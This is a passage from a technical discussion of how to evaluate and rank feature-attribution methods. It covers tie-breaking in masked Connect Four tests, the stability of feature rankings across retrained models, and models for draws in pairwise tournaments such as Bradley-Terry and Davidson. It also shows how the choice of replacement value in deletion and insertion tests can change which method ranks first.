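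Suppose a Connect Four board has ten pieces and the masker may reveal five. Seven pieces share the top score, and three of those are crucial because they form the line that the player can complete. If the software picks five of the seven at random, six of the 21 possible selections contain all three crucial pieces, twelve contain two, and three contain one. The player sees the whole line with probability 6/21 = 2/7, about 29%, and sees 3 × 5/7 ≈ 2.14 crucial pieces on average.

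A method that scored the crucial pieces slightly above the other four would show the whole line on every board. A method with random scores would show it on one board in twelve. The tied attribution is useful because it rules out three irrelevant pieces, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining pieces should fill the five places.

How much the player loses from a broken tie depends on the decision. If the player needs the whole line, the 29% matters more than the average of 2.14. In the either-suffices model from the first section, the player loses nothing from a tie between the two useful features, because seeing either one alone is equally useful.

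Random tie-breaking penalises methods that give many features the maximum score, as the Frank-Wolfe method often does in Connect Four. That method searches for a good set of pieces, and its objective does not rank the pieces within the set. In the check with winning lines by Wäldchen and colleagues, only the top three pieces counted. If seven pieces tie at the maximum, choosing three of them at random gives the right three on one board in 35, on average. The method's weights add up to at most $k$, so no more than $k$ pieces can have the maximum weight of 1. Setting $k$ to the number of pieces that the test reveals would therefore prevent more pieces than that from tying at the maximum.

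### Rules for breaking ties

| Rule | Crucial pieces shown, out of 3 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.14 on average | Adds noise |
| Fixed order | 1, 2 or 3, depending on where they are | Favours some positions |
| Reveal the whole group | 3 | Shows seven pieces instead of five |

Random choice treats all tied features equally. With one draw per board, 500 boards like the one above would give the 29% a standard error of 2 percentage points. Repeating the draw and averaging reduces this noise, and here a program could try all 21 selections instead. The average is still 29%, so repetition doesn't remove the penalty for ties. The penalty seems fair if the task is to choose five pieces.

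Breaking ties in a fixed order, such as left to right, gives the same result every time. Sorting software may do this without the researcher noticing, by leaving tied items in their stored order. The player sees all three crucial pieces if they are among the first five of the seven, but only one if they are the last three. In a table of data, whoever arranged the columns may have put the most important ones first, and a method that scores every feature the same would then look good. Repeating the test with the order reversed would expose this. Researchers could also break ties with a second method's scores, but then they would be testing the combination of the two methods.

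Revealing all the tied features avoids an arbitrary choice but rewards methods that produce ties. A method that gave every piece the same score would reveal the full board, and revealing the full board beat every attribution method in the tournament.

Varying the budget shows how much a result depends on where the cut-off falls. In the example, the chance of showing the whole line is 3% with a budget of three pieces, 11% with four, 29% with five, 57% with six and 100% with seven. A method that ranked the crucial pieces first would reach 100% at three. A test with a single budget would not show the jump between six and seven. Budgets below half the pieces would give PI-50, the network in the tournament, boards unlike those it was trained on.

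The best default for comparing methods under a fixed budget is to break ties at random and repeat the draw. Researchers should also report how often a tied group crossed the cut-off, because a low score in those cases could mean either that the method picked the wrong features or that it picked the right ones along with too many others.

### Differences smaller than the noise

Methods that estimate scores by sampling rarely produce exact ties. Two features that matter equally might score 0.120 and 0.126, and the software then ranks one above the other even though the difference is only sampling noise. Another run could reverse the order, so ranking from a single run amounts to breaking the tie at random, but only once and without anyone knowing.

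Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how far down a ranking remains reliable when the same method runs repeatedly on the same input. They run it 50 times and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. The distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)},$$

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the distance is 0.55 when their means are one standard deviation apart, 0.81 at two and 0.98 at four. A ranking is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which every two of the top $k$ features are at least a chosen distance apart.

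The comparison covered 50 inputs from each of four datasets. With a random forest, SHAP's ranking stayed reliable at least as far down as LIME's for every input in two datasets, and for 74% and 96% of inputs in the other two. DiCE's scores, which are derived from altered inputs that change the prediction, were often little better than random ones.

On two of the datasets, SHAP returned nearly the same scores on every run, so its features were perfectly separable. Separability doesn't measure faithfulness, though, because a program that scored features by alphabetical order would also separate them perfectly. The measure also describes single runs, and averaging over several runs can make a ranking reliable even when its separability is low. If two scores are one standard deviation apart, their distance is only 0.55, but after 50 independent runs their averages differ by about five standard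 errors.

If a test's budget lets the masker reveal only the five top-ranked pieces, the order of those five is irrelevant. Noise matters only if it could move a piece across the cut-off, so the fifth and sixth pieces deserve more attention than the first and second.

### The places a feature could hold

Many rankings use global importance, which describes a model's general behaviour instead of one prediction. It is usually the average absolute size of a feature's attribution over many inputs, so the choice of inputs also adds noise. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, ranked the features of a model of bicycle hire using samples of 50 inputs. Two features, the month and whether it was a working day, swapped ranks between samples. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of samples and another in 29.1%.

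Their remedy is to report every place that a feature could hold. They begin with the true importances, meaning those that an unlimited number of inputs would give. With $p$ features, a feature's best and worst places are

$$\text{best} = 1 + \#\{\text{more important features}\}, \qquad \text{worst} = p - \#\{\text{less important features}\}.$$

A feature's rank-set contains every place from its best to its worst. (Neuhof and Benjamini count from the bottom, but counting from the top is easier to follow.) If four features have true importances of 5, 3, 3 and 1, the two tied features each have the rank-set {2, 3}.

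The true importances are unknown, so the method tests every pair of features. Because scores on the same input are often related, it uses a paired test, which looks at the difference between the two features' scores on each input. It then corrects for the number of tests to keep the probability of any false verdict below a chosen level, such as 5%. Counting only the verdicts that pass gives an interval for each feature. Suppose the tests on four features find that A is more important than C and D, and B is more important than D, but the other comparisons are inconclusive.

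| Feature | More important than | Less important than | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, D | – | 1–2 |
| B | D | – | 1–3 |
| C | – | A | 2–4 |
| D | – | A, B | 3–4 |

These intervals are simultaneous, which means there is at least a 95% probability that all four contain the true places. Someone who wants to be confident of including the top two features has to keep all three of A, B and C, since each could be in second place or higher.

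The example also shows why noisy ties are harder to handle than exact ones. The tests can't separate A from B or B from C, but they do separate A from C, so the three don't form a tied group to reveal or hide as a whole. An inconclusive test also doesn't mean that two features are equally important, because more inputs might separate them.

The intervals tend to be too wide. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, intervals meant to have 90% coverage had almost 100%. Features that a model ignores also widen the intervals. In a dataset with 118 features, 31 had an importance of exactly zero, so each of those could have any rank from 88 to 118. The researchers suggest removing such features before ranking the rest.

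The same procedure could work for a single Connect Four board when the scores are averages over random orders of revealing the pieces. Each order would then be treated as one input, provided that it yields a contribution for every piece.

### Small changes to the training data

Even exactly calculated scores can depend on a handful of training examples. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study this for decision trees and random forests in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*. A tree sorts each input into a leaf, and the leaf's output is the share of its training examples that belong to the target class. The researchers keep the tree's structure fixed and ask how much the Shapley values could change if a few more examples with unknown labels landed in the leaves.

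A leaf with 30 examples, 10 of them in the target class, outputs 0.333. One extra example would move the output to 10/31 = 0.323 or 11/31 = 0.355, depending on its label. The range would be narrower if the leaf had twice as many examples. Each feature's Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs, so a range for every leaf gives a range for every Shapley value. The user chooses only the total number of extra examples. The method then either finds the worst way to distribute them among the leaves or averages over likely ways.

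The order of two features may be certain even if the ranges of their scores overlap. Suppose the scores are 1 and 0.95 times the output of the leaf above. The first ranges from 0.323 to 0.355 and the second from 0.306 to 0.337, but the first is always larger because both depend on the same leaf. One should calculate the range of the difference between the scores to find out whether their order can change. That difference is also a weighted sum of leaf outputs, so the same approach should work.

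### What equally good models agree on

Retraining can produce models that fit the data about equally well but rely on different features. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2023) proposes reporting only what all the good models agree on. If they disagree about which of two features ranks higher, the explanation leaves those features unranked relative to each other. The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of features and not others.

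In their demonstration, five neural networks learned a function in which features 1 and 2 play identical roles, feature 3 has a smaller effect and feature 4 has none. For one input at which features 1 and 2 had the same value, their SHAP scores averaged 3.90 and 4.65 across the networks, so an ordinary ranking would put feature 2 first. Four networks gave that order, but the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, reversed it. All five ranked both features above feature 3. The partial order therefore places features 1 and 2 above feature 3 without ranking them against each other. It leaves out feature 4 because its contribution was positive in some networks and negative in others.

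For some types of model, including additive models and random forests, Laberge and colleagues can check whether attributions agree across every model whose error is below a chosen limit, without training each one. A higher limit includes more models, so fewer comparisons between features hold in all of them. In a study of house prices, they chose a limit just above the lowest possible error, but predictions for the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, still ranged from $40,000 to $83,000. In all the models, the house's poor quality and small ground floor lowered its predicted price most. Having no garage lowered the prediction in the best-fitting model, but not in all the others.

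Requiring unanimity keeps the comparisons from contradicting one another, because if every model ranks A above B and B above C, every model also ranks A above C. Every comparison in the partial order also appears in the ranking produced by averaging the models' scores. However, a single model that ranks two features differently from the rest can remove their comparison, even if that model is very unusual.

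### Why collinear features may have no stable ranking

Before fitting the house-price model, Laberge and colleagues removed features that correlated strongly with others, because they expected those to increase disagreement. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove a related theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility*. It concerns global importance and three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature a higher importance.
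- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that retraining could produce.
- It ranks every feature if it leaves no pair tied or unranked. (The paper calls this completeness, but it has nothing to do with additive completeness.)

If retraining can reverse the order of two features, no ranking can include every feature, stay stable across retraining, and be faithful to each model. Suppose feature 1 is more important than feature 2 in one model and less important in another. A ranking of every feature must put one of them first, say feature 1. A stable ranking must then put feature 1 first for the second model too, but a ranking faithful to that model must put feature 2 first.

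The proof is short because it assumes the disagreement between models. That disagreement comes from collinearity, meaning strong correlation between features. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model produces an equally accurate model with the two importances swapped. If training is also symmetric in the two features, either order of importance is equally likely.

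Correlation alone doesn't have this effect. In a breast-cancer dataset, two measurements of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of 50 retrained models. In a set of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and the length of the credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order never changed. The paper is therefore wrong to describe ranking any collinear pair as a coin flip. Its own formula gives a better picture. If the average gap between two importances is $\Delta$ and the gap varies between models with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of models with the less common order is about

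$$\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% when the features are equally important on average, 16% when the gap equals one standard deviation and 2% when it equals two.

Breaking ties between features can create disagreement between models that isn't in their scores. In the paper's simplified account of boosted trees, which are built one after another, one of a group of interchangeable features gets the highest score and the rest tie. With five such features, two retrained models rank a given pair in opposite orders only 8% of the time, because the pair is usually tied in at least one of them. If the software breaks those ties at random, the figure rises to 50%.

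### Averaging over retrained models

The paper's remedy, DASH, ranks one feature above another only when the average gap between them is larger than chance would explain, and otherwise reports a tie. To measure that gap, it trains perhaps 25 models with different random seeds and averages each feature's importance across them. The model in use doesn't change, but training takes 25 times as much compute.

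On artificial data with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced changes of order within groups of correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. Close pairs need many more models. For the two measurements of cell size, the order still changed in 29.8% of ensembles of 25. The paper reports no changes with 50, but only 50 models existed, so every ensemble of that size was probably the same one. Its formula for the number of models needed to bring changes down to 5% is

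$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

which gives about 120 for this pair. As with rank-sets, a reported tie may only mean that there were too few models to find a small difference.

To see how common unstable rankings are, the researchers trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models ranked the two in the less common order. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

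A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair, whether or not either feature matters much. The survey therefore doesn't support the paper's statement that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets. The researchers also call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models often fail to reveal a pair that is only just unstable. But a stable pair can also cross the threshold by luck, and this is more likely to happen at least once when a dataset has many pairs. A pair whose order changes in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of crossing. With 20 such pairs, assuming independence, the chance that at least one crosses is 79%. This probably explains some of the difference between small and large datasets.

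### One model or many

The theorem rules out a ranking of global importance that works for every retrained model. It still allows a faithful ranking of all the features of one fixed model, because that ranking needn't agree with any other model's. It also doesn't apply to the Connect Four tournament, where attributions explain single moves by one network. Ties there come from the attribution method or from noise in its estimates.

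The researchers argue that when retraining makes global rankings unstable, attributions for single predictions are at least as unstable on average. Their argument assumes that averaging over inputs leaves the gap between two features unchanged, which needn't be true. For example, if feature 1 determines the output for half of all inputs and feature 2 for the other half, their global importances are equal, so slight differences between models can reverse the global order. But each prediction still has one clear main feature in every model.

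Attributions for single predictions can also be unstable, however. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, 43.2% of 6,602 refused loan applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging the attributions over all 25 would show what models trained on these data tend to rely on. But an applicant who asks why the lender's model refused the loan needs the attribution for that model, even if retraining would have produced a different attribution.

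## How should wins, losses and draws be turned into a ranking?

A game between two attribution methods can end in a draw. In the Connect Four tournament, Wäldchen and colleagues counted each draw as half a win for each side. Another option is to ignore draws and count only the games that one side won. If method A plays method B 1,000 times, with 450 wins, 200 draws and 350 losses, A's win rate is 55% under the first rule and 56.25% under the second.

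| Rule | A's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A draw is half a win | 550/1,000 = 0.55 | 0.014 |
| Draws don't count | 450/800 = 0.5625 | 0.018 |

The first number estimates how many points A earns per game, and the second estimates how likely A is to win a game that isn't drawn. The two can differ widely. If A had 9 wins, 990 draws and 1 loss, the first number would be 0.504 and the second would be 0.9.

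The evidence that A is better is about equally strong under both rules. With $W$ wins, $L$ losses and $n$ games, the score exceeds one half by $(W-L)/2n$ if draws are half-wins and by $(W-L)/2(W+L)$ if they don't count. Ignoring the draws makes A's lead 25% larger here, but it also makes the standard error about 25% larger. Under either rule, the lead is about

$$\frac{W-L}{\sqrt{W+L}} = \frac{100}{\sqrt{800}} \approx 3.5$$

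standard errors.

The half-win rule suits a test of usefulness better, because it measures expected utility when a draw is worth midway between a win and a loss. The Connect Four network trained with such values, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Alternative ranking measures to predict international football results* (2024) lists two further rules. The first gives both sides a full win for each draw, which would make the result 650 to 550, a score of 0.542. The second gives each draw to a random side, which leaves the expected score at 0.55 but adds noise, raising the standard error to 0.016.

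### Strengths and Elo ratings

To rank more than two methods, one can estimate a strength for each. In the Bradley-Terry model, method $i$ has a strength $\pi_i$ and beats method $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, a method with twice the strength of another has 2 to 1 odds of beating it. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Zermelo's work on chess in 1928 and say that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

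Under the model, odds multiply. In the tournament, the player with the full board scored 74.7% against guided backpropagation, or odds of 2.95 to 1. Guided backpropagation scored 86.1% against random choice, or 6.19 to 1. Multiplying these gives predicted odds of 18.3 to 1 for the full board against random choice, a score of 94.8%. The actual score was 93.5%, so a single scale describes these three entrants well.

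Elo ratings put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale:

$$r_i = r_0 + 400\log_{10}\pi_i.$$

The constant $r_0$ is arbitrary, so only differences between ratings are meaningful. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 200 points means an expected score of 0.76.

The basic model has no draws, but software can enter each one as half a win and half a loss. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) describes this as the convention at Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. For A and B, this method gives a strength ratio of 550/450 = 1.22, or 35 Elo points. Software that treats the 550 points as 550 wins will report a standard error of 0.016 instead of 0.014, because it does not account for draws varying less than wins and losses.

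A method that won all its games would get an infinite rating. One remedy is to assume in advance that extreme strengths are unlikely. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) show in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* that, under this assumption, a family of models gives finite scores that always rise when a method's results improve. The family includes models for graded results, so a test could also record how decisively a method won.

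### Giving draws their own probability

Two older models predict how often draws occur. Rao and Kupper's, from 1967, has a parameter $\theta \ge 1$:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\theta\pi_j}, \qquad d_{ij} = (\theta^2-1)\,p_{ij}\,p_{ji},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the probability of a draw. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, they had in mind judges whose senses are too blunt to detect small differences. Davidson's model, from 1970, has a parameter $\nu \ge 0$ and gives the three possible results probabilities in these proportions:

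$$\text{win} : \text{loss} : \text{draw} \;=\; \pi_i \,:\, \pi_j \,:\, \nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}.$$

Davidson wanted the ratio of wins to losses to depend only on the two strengths, however common draws are. Rao and Kupper's model doesn't have this property.

For a single pairing, Davidson's strength ratio is wins divided by losses, $W/L = 450/350 = 1.29$. The draw parameter $\nu$ is draws divided by $\sqrt{WL}$, which is $200/397 = 0.50$. Two equally strong methods would then draw $\nu/(2+\nu)$, or 20%, of their games.

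| Model | Strength ratio | Draw parameter | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with half-wins | 1.22 | none | 35 |
| Rao-Kupper | 1.23 | 1.51 | 36 |
| Davidson | 1.29 | 0.50 | 44 |

Davidson's model gives the same strength ratio as ignoring draws, so we still have to choose between the two simple rules. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, objects to this ratio with an example. With draws counted as half-wins, 48 wins to 24 and 32 wins to 8 with 32 draws both give 48 points to 24. Davidson's model gives a strength ratio of 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. Edwards argues that many draws suggest two players are close in strength, and recommends estimating strengths from half-wins first and the draw parameter afterwards.

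The 1,000 games between A and B can't show which model is better, because Davidson's model, Rao and Kupper's, and the alternative Edwards proposes all reproduce the 45%, 20% and 35% exactly. The models differ in how they combine results across pairings. Davidson's multiplies the odds of winning against losing from one pairing to the next, while Edwards's multiplies the ratios of points. Data from three or more entrants could show which assumption fits better, but only if researchers publish wins, draws and losses separately. Wäldchen and colleagues instead published scores that count a draw as half a win.

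In a balanced round robin, every pair plays the same number of games. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) note in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that Davidson's model then gives the same order as a points table that counts draws as half-wins, whatever the draw parameter. Bradley-Terry with half-wins also gives this order, but Rao and Kupper's model doesn't always. The Connect Four tournament was balanced, so a points table is enough to order its entrants. A model becomes useful when some pairs have played more games than others, or when someone wants to predict a result.

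The chance of a draw may also depend on how good both sides are. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) analyzes 19,453 chess games between players with similar ratings and finds that stronger pairs drew more often. A single draw parameter would miss this. Glickman's model allows for it and for the advantage of moving first. In Connect Four, a perfect player who moves first can always win, so each method should start half the games in every pairing.

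### What one ranking can hide

Suppose method A beats B by 600 games to 400, B beats C by 600 to 400, and C beats A by 600 to 400. Each method has 1,000 points from 2,000 games, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same strength and predicts 500 to 500 in every pairing. Each result is more than six standard errors from that prediction. Reversing all three results would leave the totals, and therefore the ratings, unchanged. Hamilton and colleagues show that the model's assumption about odds is equivalent to assuming that a cycle is as likely in one direction as in the other.

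Cycles are possible in Connect Four because different opponents lead the game into different positions. One method might pick pieces well on crowded boards and so do best against opponents that prolong the game. A table of results for every pairing shows any such cycles, and comparing it with the model's predictions shows how much the ranking leaves out.

The tournament had no cycles. We can order the methods so that each scored above 50% against every method after it: Frank-Wolfe, guided backpropagation, DeepSHAP, gradient, deep Taylor, LRP and SmoothGrad. But the order of the first three changes if we rank them by average score.

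| Method | All eight opponents | Without SmoothGrad and random choice | Against the full board | Against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 58.6% | 51.0% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| Frank-Wolfe | 58.3% | 51.3% | 29.4% | 84.8% |
| DeepSHAP | 57.8% | 50.2% | 26.3% | 87.1% |

Guided backpropagation has the best average partly because it beat SmoothGrad and random choice by wider margins than Frank-Wolfe did. Without those two weak opponents, Frank-Wolfe comes first. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but dropping weak opponents can also change the order when the gaps are large. Adding or removing entrants would not change the expected order if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, but when it is only roughly right, whoever chooses the entrants influences the ranking.

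### Everyone against everyone, or one common opponent

Playing every method against the same opponent takes fewer pairings than a round robin. A round robin with nine methods has 36 pairings, and a tenth method adds nine more. With a common opponent, each new method adds only one pairing and leaves the earlier scores unchanged.

But the result then depends on that opponent. In the table above, Frank-Wolfe is first of the three against the full board and last against random choice. Kargi and Salinas warn of the same problem in benchmarks that compare every language model with one fixed baseline, and add that a very strong or very weak baseline makes models hard to tell apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the number of games needed to detect a small difference in strength is proportional to $1/p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the typical score against the opponent. An opponent that wins 90% of the time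 therefore requires almost three times as many games as an evenly matched one.

Playing each method against a common opponent is reasonable when that opponent is of interest in itself. The player with the full board is one such opponent, because the gap between it and a method measures how much the method loses by hiding half the colours. Letting two methods play each other is a more direct way to decide which is better.

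### How much of a difference is noise?

For 1,000 evenly matched games without draws, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/1{,}000} \approx 0.016,$$

so the 95% interval is about 3 percentage points either way, or 22 Elo points. If a fifth of the games are draws, it shrinks slightly, to 2.8 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point without draws would take about 9,600 games.

Playing more games with the same trained network doesn't show how much the result depends on that network. Suppose researchers retrain the player five times, and A's scores against B over 1,000 games with each network are 58%, 47%, 55%, 49% and 56%. The average is 53%. For a conclusion about networks trained this way, each network counts as one observation. The 95% interval based on the variation between the five scores runs from about 47% to 59%, so B could well be better on average. Pooling the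 5,000 games would give an interval of 51.6% to 54.4% and make A seem clearly better, because it ignores the variation between networks. Wäldchen and colleagues used one trained network throughout, so we can't estimate that variation from their results.

Rankings of language models have the same weakness when another model judges the answers. Kargi and Salinas report that on the Arena-Hard benchmark, Gemini-2.5 scored 79.0% (±2 points) with one judge and 49.1% (±2.5 points) with another, falling from second place to eighth. Neither margin of error covers a change this large, because resampling the answers repeats the same judge's biases every time.

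Testing more pairings also produces more false differences. If all nine entrants in a tournament were equally good and researchers tested each of the 36 pairings at the 5% level, they would expect 1.8 false differences and would find at least one 84% of the time. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 36, so a score from 1,000 games must be about 5 percentage points from 50%, instead of 3, to count as a real difference. In the tournament, every result between the top three methods and the next three passes this stricter test, since the closest was 56.7%. No result within either group passes even the uncorrected test.

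### When to call two methods tied

As with features, an inconclusive test doesn't show that two methods are equally good. To claim that they are, researchers can choose a margin of practical equivalence, a difference too small to matter, and call the methods equivalent only if the whole interval for the score lies within that margin. With a margin of 3 points, the interval must lie between 47% and 53%.

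| Score | Games | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.8% | 1,000 | 46.7–52.9% | Undecided |
| 49.8% | 4,000 | 48.3–51.3% | Equivalent |
| 51.0% | 50,000 | 50.6–51.4% | Better, but by too little to matter |
| 55.0% (A against B) | 1,000 | 52.2–57.8% | Better, perhaps by less than the margin |

The first row is DeepSHAP's result against guided backpropagation, so their tie means only that the tournament couldn't separate them. They would count as equivalent if the margin were 5 points.

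Researchers should choose the margin based on the decision at stake, before they see the results. A developer choosing between a method that needs one pass through the network and one that needs thousands might accept a score several points lower to use the faster one. If both need the same amount of computation, even a small gain is worth having. Choosing a margin for Connect Four is harder, since nobody needs an attribution method to win at it.

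The rank-sets from the previous section are a good way to report such a ranking. If we use the corrected tests and leave out the full board and random choice, DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation and Frank-Wolfe could each rank anywhere from first to third. The gradient, LRP and deep Taylor could each rank anywhere from fourth to sixth, and SmoothGrad is seventh.

Researchers can also apply a margin to each comparison before they compute a ranking. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) treats each data set as a game between two learning algorithms and counts a difference within the margin as a draw. Davidson's model for handling draws fitted the results worse than simpler rules that remove draws or convert them to wins before fitting, which surprised the researchers. Part of the reason may be that Davidson's model has to predict draws as well as wins.

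### Average ranks in benchmarks without contests

Most comparisons of attribution methods use average ranks instead of games. Researchers compute several measures of quality on several models and data sets, rank the methods on each, and average the ranks, with a lower rank being better. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) does this for its own method, which gives a feature credit for reducing the variation in the model's output around one input. It compares the method with KernelSHAP and LIME on three data sets, with three models for each.

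| Method | Settings entered | Average ranks |
|---|---|---|
| VARSHAP | 3 | 3.39, 3.39, 3.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 2 | 3.74, 4.86 |
| LIME | 3 | 5.51, 5.67, 5.81 |

Averaging ranks is equivalent to counting wins in a round robin. A method ranked third of eight has beaten five of the others and lost to two. VARSHAP's best average rank of 3.39 therefore means it won about 66% of its comparisons, against 61% for the better version of KernelSHAP. Like a points table, an average rank depends on which methods are compared and can hide cycles. It also counts a narrow win as much as a large one.

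Entering several versions of one method can even reverse the order of two methods. Suppose A beats B on three measures and B beats A on two. If they are the only entrants, A has the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6. Then B's developers enter two slightly worse copies of B, which always finish directly behind it. A still finishes first on three measures but falls from second to fourth on the other two, so its average becomes 2.2. B's average stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither method has changed. The table includes three versions of VARSHAP and two of KernelSHAP, so this effect may have helped VARSHAP. Entering one version of each method, with settings chosen on separate data, would avoid it.

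The average also depends on which measures go into it. Gajewski and colleagues measured faithfulness, stability under small changes to the input, and simplicity. KernelSHAP, with replacement values drawn from the data, ranked first on all three faithfulness measures in their standard form, but came last on two of them when black was the replacement value. VARSHAP leads overall mostly because of its ranks on stability and simplicity. (The twelve ranks listed for this version of KernelSHAP average 4.1 rather than 3.74, so the overall figures may weight the measures unequally.) Someone who needs to know what drove a prediction should look at the faithfulness ranks separately, because a simple and stable attribution can still highlight the wrong features.

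## Would another benchmark give the same ranking?

Playing more games narrows the margin of error around a ranking, but it doesn't show whether a different test would produce the same order. Changing one setting of a test can reverse the order of two methods. Suppose the bank from the first section gives each applicant 10 points, plus 2 for every year in the current job and 5 for each guarantor. An applicant with 8 years and one guarantor gets 31 points. The gradient is 2 for the job and 5 for the guarantor, so it ranks the guarantor first. Gradient times input gives 16 and 5, so it ranks the job first.

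A deletion test favours the order that lowers the output sooner, and that depends on how the test removes a feature.

| Removing a feature means | Output, job removed first | Output, guarantor removed first | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting it to zero | 31, 15, 10 | 31, 26, 10 | Gradient times input |
| Adding noise that lowers it by 1 on average | 31, 29, 24 | 31, 26, 24 | Gradient |

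Both methods describe the model correctly. The job contributes more points in total, while the guarantor matters more per unit of change.

### One test, many replacement values

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, make this argument for linear models in general. If the test replaces features with zero, the best order follows each feature's weight times its value. Gradient times input produces this order, as do integrated gradients and RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and scores each pixel by the average output when it stays visible. If the test adds noise, the best order follows the weights alone, which favours the gradient and SmoothGrad. (Their proof has a sign error. The noise they use raises each feature by 0.5 on average, which makes the best order the reverse of the one they give. The result holds for noise that lowers the features, as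 in the table.)

Deep networks have the same problem. Picard and colleagues ran deletion tests of more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and varied only the replacement value. The values included black, the mean colour, random noise and a local average. The ranking changed substantially from one value to the next, both on ResNet50 and on a vision transformer, a network with a very different design.

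Insertion rankings on ResNet50 changed much less, but a ranking can be stable without reflecting what mattered in the original photograph. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and about 80% of the score comes from images that are still off-manifold. Picard and colleagues argue that the test therefore favors whichever method gets the image back on-manifold in the fewest steps. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a steadier ranking, but Picard and colleagues found that this ranking also changed with the replacement value.

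None of the existing replacement values they tried both removed the information and kept the image realistic. Filling gaps with a generative model looks more natural, but if a classifier recognises huskies by the surrounding snow, the generative model will replace missing snow with more snow. Their solution is to generate, for each classifier, an image that makes the classifier's second-to-last layer output zeros. This is a better compromise, but it doesn't settle which ranking is correct.

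*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) reports a case in which two methods swap places in the ranking. The classifier is ConvNeXt, and the scores are insertion minus deletion, so higher is better.

| Replacement value | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.198 | 0.160 |
| Zero for deletion, blur for insertion | 0.253 | 0.332 |

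The first three rows apparently use one replacement value for both curves. Møller and colleagues conclude from these rows that the ranking is stable, but their main results use the combination in the last row, where integrated gradients rank first.

### A method that optimises the curves

Møller and colleagues also introduce Ra-NEM, a method that optimises the order of the pixels for these curves directly. For an image with $d$ pixels, the area under the insertion curve is

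$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p\bigl(x_{\text{top }k}\bigr),$$

where $p(x_{\text{top }k})$ is the probability of the predicted class when the image shows only the $k$ highest-ranked pixels. This is the average probability over all budgets, so a program can estimate it by drawing budgets at random.

Ra-NEM trains a second network to score every pixel using the classifier's internal activity. For each training image, the software draws six budgets for how many pixels to keep. For each budget, it keeps the highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest with black, a blurred copy of the image or noise. The scoring network is trained to keep the predicted class's probability high, while the classifier stays the same. The trained scoring network is about 3,000 times faster than RISE. The table gives insertion minus deletion for four classifiers.

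| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 | 0.374 |

Ra-NEM scored highest of nine methods on three classifiers but came fifth on VGG16. RISE scored higher than integrated gradients on average, but lower on two of the four classifiers.

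A high score for Ra-NEM shows mainly that the scoring network learned its objective well enough to apply it to new images. A version trained only with noise scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, almost as much as the full version, so the network didn't just adapt to the test's own replacement values. But it may have learned which fragments make the classifier respond strongly when the rest of the picture is missing. These fragments may differ from the pixels that mattered in the full photograph, as the masks shaped like a bird's head showed in an earlier section.

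As a further check, Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights and found that Ra-NEM's maps changed almost completely. They take this as evidence that the method doesn't simply outline the object. However, a program that used the classifier's internal activity to outline objects would also fail once that activity was scrambled.

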